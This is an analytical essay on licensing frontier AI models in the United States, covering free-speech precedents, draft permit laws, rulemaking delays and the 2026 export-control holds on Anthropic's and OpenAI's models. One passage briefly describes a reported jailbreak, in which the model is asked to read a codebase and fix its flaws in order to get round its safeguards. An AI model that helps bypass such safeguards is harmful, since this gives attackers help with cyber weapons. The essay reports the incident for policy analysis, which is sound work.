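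*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore the more useful precedent, though less famous. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that courts must consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. This usually means intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show an important interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

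*Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee because the Sixth Circuit never withdrew it. But the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licences were lawful, because the government had just changed the rules. In 2001 the Second Circuit also treated computer code as speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Together these cases suggest that a program's author can challenge a restriction on speech grounds but may still lose.

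### From licences to notification

Under Commerce Department rules that took effect in January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code online without a licence or a review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the internet address by the time of publication. Many commercial encryption products needed a one-time technical review instead of a licence for each sale. Under a later version of the rules, exporters of many products could start selling 30 days after filing a complete request, unless the department put the request on hold. Some sales, particularly of more sensitive products to foreign governments, still required licences.

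Bernstein tried to challenge the remaining rules, but he lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing. A change in policy had given him most of what he wanted, but his case left nothing that another software author could rely on in court.

Under the 30-day review, an exporter could go ahead if the government did not respond in time. Congress had abandoned this default for drugs in 1962, but it was easier to accept for encryption. Strong programs were already available abroad, so stopping one American product did little to keep encryption from foreign users.

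Notification would be a weaker safeguard for a new frontier model than for encryption software. Telling the government when the weights go online would give it no chance to prevent harm, since people could copy them within minutes. A time-limited review could work, but the rule for missed deadlines would matter much more than it does for encryption. If a missed deadline meant permission, an understaffed agency could approve a dangerous model without finishing its review.

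### Mark and Scher's case for AI licensing

In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Alex Mark applies these cases to frontier models. Mark wrote the paper under the supervision of Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The institute calls it a starting point for future work because constitutional law lies outside its team's expertise.

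Mark first separates a model's training algorithms from its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python, and they read and discuss each other's code, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle. The First Amendment therefore probably protects the algorithms. Nobody discusses a model's billions or trillions of weights one by one, so Mark considers them closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and concludes that they are probably unprotected.

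Mark reads the Ninth Circuit as having refused to protect object code. Fletcher's panel left that question open, since Snuffle did not involve any object code. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Patel had gone further and suggested that object code was also a protected language. The essay opposes a general right to distribute weights. The precedents on object code are therefore weaker than Mark suggests, though his practical point about what people can read is still strong.

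Mark thinks courts would probably protect a model's text as an extension of the user's own speech, without giving the model any rights. A release licence could then be an administrative prior restraint even if the weights were unprotected, because refusing the licence would deny users a tool for writing. He argues that such a licence could survive if it set clear standards, required a prompt decision, allowed court review and made the government justify any refusal. A licence that a court found content-neutral would not need all of these safeguards.

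Safety tests make it hard to predict which rules would apply. Some concern what a model does, such as whether it can copy itself to another computer, while others concern what it writes, such as whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon. A court might therefore call a test of the second kind content-based and apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

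For that situation Mark relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The ruling helps an AI agency show that preventing future catastrophes is a compelling interest, but it concerned a criminal ban rather than a permit system, so it does not settle how long an agency can make a developer wait.

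Mark's proposal also conflicts with *Freedman* over the burden of proof. He wants the developer to make a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Under *Freedman*, the government must prove that it may suppress something. Congress could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to file evidence with the agency, and requiring the agency to prove the danger if it refuses a licence and the dispute reaches court. That would reverse the usual burden in licensing.

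### Are weights or outputs speech?

Salib (2024), a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because they do not express anyone's thoughts. He compares developers to parents, who do not express themselves through everything their child says. He accepts that government regulation of tools that help people speak is still subject to First Amendment review, though a lighter one. So even on his view, the First Amendment would limit how an agency could license chatbots.

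Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that a restriction on AI may raise serious constitutional questions if it affects human speakers or readers, even though the model itself is not human. This is probably the best argument against a broad release licence, because people still have an interest in reading a model's answers even though software chose the words.

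Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, goes further and argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. He warns that otherwise the government would decide which answers an AI system may give. A different essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves pure speech, so courts should apply strict scrutiny to rules aimed at them. If courts accepted that view, the fact that nobody can read model weights would do little to help the government's case.

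The history of press licensing is another objection to treating weights as mere machinery. A printing press is also a machine that nobody reads, but licensing printers was part of the system that the First Amendment was meant to prevent. The comparison is limited because a press only reproduces what someone has written, while a frontier model can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software without anyone reading its output.

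The civil liberties group FIRE draws a similar distinction in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* between models that provide information and agents that act in the world. It defends free-speech protection for the former, citing a Ninth Circuit ruling that readers poisoned by wild mushrooms could not sue the publisher of an inaccurate guide. But it accepts that agents may not raise the same First Amendment issues. A licence limited to dangerous actions would therefore be easier to defend than one covering everything a model writes.

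The US government's use of export controls on AI models in 2026 has made the question more urgent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called for test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, TheZvi quotes Ball's call but answers the slogan "code is speech" by pointing out that the government already regulates a lot of speech.

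### What courts decided in 2026

The closest ruling came from the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, had fought New Jersey for eight years over whether it could share them. The court accepted that computer code can be protected speech but ruled against the company because it had not provided enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

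An AI developer would therefore need to show how people use weights to communicate. It could present evidence that researchers exchange weights to reproduce experiments or study how models work. This evidence would probably be more persuasive from a university that publishes a research model than from a company that sells access to a hosted one, because the company's customers never see the weights.

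Other cases have dealt with narrower questions. In March 2026 a federal court in California considered a state law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The court found that the law probably regulated only commercial speech and probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Trump administration had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The ruling protected the company's own statements and did not decide whether its Claude model was speech.

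Lawsuits over chatbots may produce an answer sooner. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes a case that a court allowed to go ahead while expressing caution about protecting chatbot outputs at such an early stage, but the parties then agreed to settle. In another case, covered in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. A ruling on liability would still not settle what a licensing agency can do, because liability means paying damages after an answer causes harm, whereas licensing requires permission before anyone can use the model.

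### The deadline and the route to court

If releasing a model counts as speech, Congress should put a firm deadline in the statute itself. The deadline must cover the whole process, including inspections, security reviews and any referral to the White House. The statute must also limit requests for more information, or the agency could keep restarting the deadline, as the FDA did with thalidomide.

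The Supreme Court has never set one maximum wait for every licence. The most useful figures come from *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about customs officers seizing allegedly obscene pictures. To avoid striking down the customs law, the Court read it as giving the government 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 more to finish it. The total of 74 days is about three and a half weeks longer than a leading AI model typically stays ahead.

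For a content-based licence, the agency should have to approve the model or sue by the deadline. The model could stay unreleased while a court quickly decided the case, so a missing test result would not automatically put dangerous weights online. If the agency neither approved nor sued, the restraint on release would have to end. The government would carry the burden of proof, so ordinary court review of the agency's record would probably not be enough.

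A content-neutral licence could use a simpler procedure, with a fixed deadline, listed grounds for refusal, written reasons and a right to sue. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a state's ordinary court procedures were fast enough for an adult-business licence with neutral criteria. If Congress built the licence on export law, it would need to provide for court review expressly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from APA review.

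Drafters cannot be sure which category a court would choose, so the stricter procedure is safer. It would leave the agency little time to start testing after an application arrived, so the developer would have to give the agency access to the model during training, or at least several weeks before applying.

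## Model permit laws written for AI

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft of an AI licensing law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group's *Release* (2024) presents the act as model legislation, a text that members of Congress can adopt or adapt. The act would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to issue and refuse permits. A year later the group published a second version, which gives much of the checking to private auditors.

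### Four tiers and four permits

*RTFB*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), goes through the 2024 bill section by section. The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system that used fewer than 10²⁴ operations in its final training run starts in the low-concern tier, and its developer needs no permit. That limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

The developer of a medium-concern system must register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer must stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern and needs permits. The high-concern tier also covers any system at or very near the frontier, even if no test has found a dangerous ability.

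The agency would have 12 months to define a fourth tier, "extremely high-concern", and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying such systems. It would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer has a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. Mowshowitz thinks no such system could currently meet these requirements, so the top tier would work as a ban.

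The developer of a high-concern system needs separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A hardware permit covers one collection of machines, a weights permit covers one set of weights, and a deployment permit covers the final version of one model for a specific set of users. The developer must apply for a new deployment permit if it substantially changes the model or the set of users. Adding a feature that was not in the original training permit also requires a new application, although Mowshowitz found it unclear what counts as a feature.

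Developers of specialised systems can use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objects that the fast track should depend mainly on what a system can do, not on what the developer plans to use it for. As an example, Jules Robins, a reader whose comments he published, suggested that the best way to predict supply and demand might be to build a model that can forecast events across the whole planet.

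### Scores, panels and appeals

The agency would score each application against criteria that it updates at least once a year. An applicant for a training permit would get credit for stating the most capable system it intends to build, explaining why that would be safe, and offering a theory that predicts how the system's abilities will develop. The applicant would also need a plan in case the predictions fail, which may include halting the training run. For deployment, the agency would consider evidence of alignment, plans for monitoring the system and shutting it down, and the danger that the system could help build biological weapons or copy itself.

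The agency cannot automatically refuse a permit to a developer that wants to publish its model's weights. Mowshowitz argues that such a developer would fail most of the deployment criteria anyway, because it cannot trace users or shut the model down once other people have copies.

The agency randomly chooses a panel of three officials to decide each application. The drafters call these officials "AI Judges", although they are human. The panel has 60 days to evaluate the application, with help from private technical evaluators, and can approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The drafters allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to meet this deadline, so a developer could not safely rely on it.

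An unsuccessful developer can appeal to a fixed board, which may consider issues *de novo*, without deferring to the panel. After that, the developer can go to court. The bill sets an unusual standard for lawsuits over the agency's rules. If a rule makes a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court may not weaken it without clear and convincing evidence that doing so poses no major security risk, or that the agency exceeded its authority. This standard doesn't cover decisions on single permits, where the APA's ordinary tests would apply unless another provision replaced them.

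A board that decides afresh could consider new test results, which would help if the model had changed since the panel's decision. The private evaluators could repeat the mistake of the EPA's advisers at Seabrook, but the agency could avoid this by putting every evaluator's report in the record and giving the developer a few days to respond.

### The argument over discretion

Mowshowitz supports much of the bill but dislikes how much it leaves to the agency's judgement. One scoring factor is the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. He worries that the government could use this to refuse a permit to someone it disliked, or to shut out newcomers. He would prefer a defined set of safety requirements to a points system. Under the bill, a developer could spend heavily on a model and try to score well on everything without knowing what score it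 needed. Choosing panels at random makes the result even harder to predict.

Scores could also make refusals hard to review under *State Farm*, since a court cannot tell why a total was 62 out of 100 unless the panel gives its reasons for each mark.

The drafters have argued that AI changes faster than Congress passes laws and that today's technical definitions might be outdated in two years, so the agency needs the power to change them. Mowshowitz accepts part of this argument because developers can find ways around fixed rules. If a regulator may not ask whether a company is acting in good faith, it will need stricter rules for everyone. This is a good reason to give the agency discretion over tests and thresholds, but a weaker one for letting it judge a company's reputation. The agency could consider only reputational facts it can prove, such as past permit violations.

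Mowshowitz also thinks that the appeals guard against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants extra protection because convicting an innocent person is so serious. With AI models, the more serious mistake is approving a dangerous one, yet the company is the one that gets several chances. Robins noticed that the bill partly addresses this by giving a second official in the agency, the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, legal standing to challenge an agency head who is not cautious enough. Such an official could have opposed the reactor at Kemmerer, where nobody did. But Robins worried that confidentiality rules could stop the deputy from acting.

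The criminal penalties could discourage developers from applying. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. A reckless developer that expected a refusal would therefore risk a shorter sentence by not applying.

### Four permits for one model

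In this invented example, Larch AI is planning a model that needs all four permits. Each panel takes the full 60 days, and Larch gets every permit on the first attempt. The last column compares the delay with the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

| Order of review | Wait before training | Wait after training | Total delay | Multiple of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permit after another | 180 days | 60 days | 240 days | 4.9 |
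| First three together, then deployment | 60 days | 60 days | 120 days | 2.4 |
| All four together | 60 days | None | 60 days | 1.2 |

The last row is not realistic, because a deployment permit covers the final version of the model and Larch does not have one before training. The shortest practical delay is therefore 120 days. The first half may do Larch little harm if it is still building its data centre. The second half does more harm, because a finished model stands idle for 11 days longer than the typical lead lasts. A request for revisions or an appeal would add to the delay.

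Updates would cause more trouble than the first release. If Larch substantially changed the model every six weeks, each new version would be ready before the panel had decided on the previous one. The agency would need to define "substantial" narrowly, or approve specified changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.

### Private audits in the 2025 version

The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced the second version of its model law, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. Before a developer can get a deployment permit, independent auditors must certify that its safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards before it issues the permit.

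The new version also covers fewer developers. It exempts those that spend less than $1 billion on training and those that build narrow AI with limited uses, so many companies that would have filed a two-page form under the 2024 version would not need to file anything. Like a compute threshold, the spending limit would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

Auditors could start work while the model was still training, and they could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Both would shorten the official review. But the audit takes time too, and a developer that had to wait for an auditor would be no better off than one waiting for a panel.

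The bigger risk is that auditors will compete by being lenient if developers choose and pay them. The agency could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their tests. It would still have to answer for the permit decision in court. If it refused a permit after a favourable audit, it would have to explain why it disagreed, which would require its own experts. Pending federal legislation would also rely on licensed private verifiers.

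The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page says the 2025 bill is ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but close to the minimum needed for protection against catastrophe. Members of Congress had already introduced a similar bill in December 2024. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), but it is now defunct.

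### How long it takes to change the rules

The agency would have to write its tests and scoring criteria before it could decide on any permits, and revise them as models improved. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect limits on rulemaking to be the largest legal obstacle to licensing AI, because government timetables are much slower than AI progress. They are less worried about due process, as long as the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

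Three procedures account for much of the delay:

- **Notice and comment.** Under the APA, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones. The comment period for an important rule is often 60 days. A major rule then usually waits another 60 days so that Congress can review it.
- **White House review.** Under an executive order of 1993, a White House office can spend up to 90 days on a significant rule before the agency proposes it, and up to 90 more before the agency makes it final.
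- **Paperwork clearance.** An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must first take comments for 60 days. The White House budget office then has up to 60 days to approve the questions. Having fewer than ten frontier developers would probably not help, because questions in a general rule count as going to ten or more.

The comment period, the two White House reviews and the wait for Congress could take 300 days, even if the paperwork clearance ran alongside them. The lead in AI would typically change hands about six times in those 300 days, which don't include the months that staff spend writing the rule.

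Mark and Scher want an AI regulator to be more agile than earlier licensing systems, which means exempting it from some of these steps. Congress could waive public comment and paperwork clearance, and the president could waive White House review. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill already contains similar exemptions. If the head of the agency decides that delay would create a major security risk, a new rule can take effect without the 60-day wait. If Congress strikes down a rule, the agency can issue it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accused the drafters of trying to avoid any check by Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz defended the first exemption but wanted the second removed.

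Each exemption would remove a safeguard. Public comment lets rivals, researchers and users point out a badly designed test before it stops a good model or lets a dangerous one through. The agency's answers to those comments also give a court a record to review. White House review can expose costs that the agency has overlooked, though it also gives the president's staff a chance to weaken or delay a rule for political reasons. Paperwork clearance protects companies from pointless or repeated questions, and losing it would matter least because the industry has so few large developers.

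Removing public comment would matter most under the 2024 bill, because outsiders have no obvious role in its permit decisions either. The agency could write a criterion without hearing from them, a panel could apply it to a confidential application, and a court could hardly set it aside. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that even a strict vetting system should publish its reasons and allow criticism and appeal. Cato analyst Will Duffield had attacked the 2024 bill as an unconstitutional prior restraint.

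A narrower exemption would keep most of the benefit of public comment. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that Congress can authorise interim final rules, which an agency issues before taking comments. An AI agency could use one to add an urgent test within days. The rule could expire after six months unless the agency had answered the comments, which would give officials a reason to read them.

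The agency could also skip rulemaking and add a test in a single permit decision, as *Wages and White Lion* seems to allow, but the developer would have little warning.

### Approval during training

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes spreading the decisions across a model's development. He based the plan on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The plan would apply to any model whose planned training run exceeds a large compute threshold.

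The developer first needs a Training Authorization, which sets out the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will progress, and the safety and security measures. During training, the regulator monitors the run and works with the developer to draw up a Certification Basis, a list of requirements the model must meet before release. The regulator sets each requirement, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets the requirements, it receives a deployment card stating how the developer may release it and which safety measures must continue.

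This plan addresses one of Mowshowitz's complaints, because the developer works towards a list of requirements instead of an unknown score. It also suits AI better than the combined reactor licence does, because Salvador's regulator can add requirements as training reveals new abilities. Most of the preparation would be done by the time the model was finished, so the final wait could be much shorter than 60 days if the experiments went well.

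The drawback is that staff would have more work, because they would have to follow every covered training run closely for months. They might also come to share the developer's assumptions, as critics say of reactor reviewers, and no outsider would be there to question the requirements. Publishing the general requirements for comment each year would help, even if those for a particular model stayed confidential.

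Salvador acknowledges that the list of requirements and the experiments will be hard to get right. He also warns that a company might secretly use a model internally before the regulator approves it. His remedies include better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for employees who report violations.

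## Models held back by the US government in summer 2026

Congress has not passed any of these model laws, but in June 2026 the Trump administration held back the newest models of two leading developers. It stopped Anthropic's with a letter under export law and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. The government has not published the evidence for either.

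### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking skills and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

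A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one.

Section 3 contains a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

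### The Fable and Mythos controls

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before it could give any "foreign person" access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mythos had gone only to selected organisations, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days before the letter. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safeguards added. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

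Lutnick cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

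David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a different account from Anthropic's, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

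According to this account, Anthropic had some informal warning. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask when officials had first raised the problem, whether they had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond, and what the company would have to do to get the controls lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

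On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the controls to let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", writing that work with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Fable returned with new safeguards that send more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute.

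Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China.

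Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore stop a model with fewer checks than it would need to license one.

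### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards a wider one and objected to making it "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

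OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Because the government had only made a request, it did not have to state legal grounds, and OpenAI had no order to appeal.

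### The secret framework

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators have written to ask for details. In De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a policy consultant lists what developers and the public still needed to know:

- which capabilities bring a model under review
- when the 30 days start, and what happens when they run out
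- how officials choose the organisations that get early access, which then numbered about 100
- how a developer can contest a decision
- what the government will report to the public

The time limit matters to developers. A company that gave the government the full 30 days and then spent 12 days with trusted partners, as OpenAI did between its preview and the reported clearance, would wait six weeks, almost as long as a leading model typically stays ahead.

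| Step | Who decided | Reasons and evidence made public | Notice | Formal recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos controls, 12 June | Commerce Secretary | Legal grounds, after Bloomberg published the letter | 90 minutes, after a reported informal request | Internal appeal and limited court claims |
| Mythos 5 cleared for some partners, 26 June | Commerce Secretary | "Significant progress", without test results | Two weeks of talks | Same as for the first letter |
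| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI's statement | Talks before the launch | None, because there was no order |
| Fable and Mythos controls lifted, 30 June | Commerce Secretary | Anthropic's reported commitments, without test results | Further talks | Not needed |
| GPT-5.6 cleared, reported 8 July | Trump administration | Press report of the clearance | Talks during the preview | None, because there was no order |
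| Review framework, August | Officials named in the order | The framework is secret | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

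The regulation is a poor fit for a ban on foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it involved no transfer of technology or source code. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

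Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce could point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access can therefore give away part of what the weights contain. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

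Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, and whether they worked was the fact in dispute.

### What remains without the APA

Even if Commerce misread the law, a court might not be able to correct the mistake. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821 (*Administrative procedure*), most decisions made under the 2018 Act "shall not be subject to" the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings, licences and court review. Commerce therefore did not have to take public comments. Even if Anthropic had held a licence, Commerce could have withdrawn it without the usual warning and chance to comply. A developer also cannot ask a court to apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

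A company can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win, as Katsas (2022) explains for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over forced labour. The company argued that the section on listing foreign firms covered threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights. The court replied that another section lets Commerce take "any other action" needed to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it.

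To win, the company had to show that Commerce had plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in reading the law was not enough. The judges also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security. *Loper Bright* probably does not help challengers, since the Supreme Court based that decision on the APA.

Katsas also doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations. This is a serious problem for anyone challenging the Anthropic letter, because the best arguments against the letter come from BIS's regulations and its old advice on cloud software. The House members pointed to a more promising argument, that the 2018 Act requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. If they are right, Kessler's admission that there was no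 interagency review would help a challenger.

A developer could also bring constitutional claims, arguing that the order restricted speech, as Bernstein argued about encryption controls, or that it took away valuable business without due process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives a company 45 days to appeal within the department to the bureau's head, Kessler. He can refuse a hearing, and the restriction stays in force unless he suspends it. Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler to overrule his own boss. An appeal would at least have required Kessler to give written reasons, but Anthropic chose to negotiate, and 18 days later it had its models back.

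Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued in part that AI outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from economic sanctions. That protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick used, so the argument looks weak. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with nothing to cancel.

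### The government's case for speed and secrecy

The government had a strong argument for acting quickly. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If attackers had a way around Fable's safeguards, each day Fable stayed online would have given them more time to use it, and ordinary rulemaking takes months. A developer can switch a hosted model back on within hours, so suspending a model by mistake does less lasting damage than leaving a dangerous one available.

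One official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

There are also good reasons for confidentiality. Publishing a jailbreak would teach people to use it, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But these reasons don't explain why officials gave Anthropic so little information, since the company had to fix the flaw. Anthropic could only infer which report had prompted the order. The ban on foreign employees may also have shut out some of the researchers best able to help.

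It also doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keeping the tests secret.

The need for speed is a better reason for a short emergency order than for one with no end date. Lutnick could have set the first letter to expire after a week unless he gave Anthropic the evidence in writing.

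### De facto licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without authority from Congress. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. With no published rules, a president could hold up one company's model while letting a rival, perhaps one his family had invested in, release its own. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would bar action like Lutnick's unless it followed the procedure in the bill.

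Cato calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval, but argues that the FDA at least has to make technical decisions about specific risks under a law that Congress passed. Companies had no reason to expect that the government would use export controls against a model, and they still do not know what would make a model safe enough to release.

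Cato is right about predictability, but a formal process can be much slower. Vanda spent nearly seven years on its jet-lag drug and the dispute over a hearing, while Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks. A developer might well prefer a quick private deal, though its customers and rivals have no say in such a deal.

Lutnick's first letter literally imposed licensing, because for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign users access to Fable. The Center for American Progress calls this a "stark contradiction" of the June order. The requirement did contradict the policy the order announced, but it did not break the order's terms, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3 and Lutnick used export powers that section 5 had left intact.

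GPT-5.6 is a better test of whether "de facto" is the right term, because OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later warned at the House hearing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models from developers that ignored the voluntary process. After that warning, few companies would treat the review as optional.

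The label therefore fits what happened to both companies. It is less certain that a general system exists, because two cases in one month do not show how the government would treat a smaller developer or one that published its weights.

### Judging a decision without a record

Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce unit that tests models. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the June controls stopped a dangerous model or were a false refusal. The unit may not publish much in future either. De Mooy cites reports that, soon after Trump signed the order, the administration told the unit to stop releasing its assessments.

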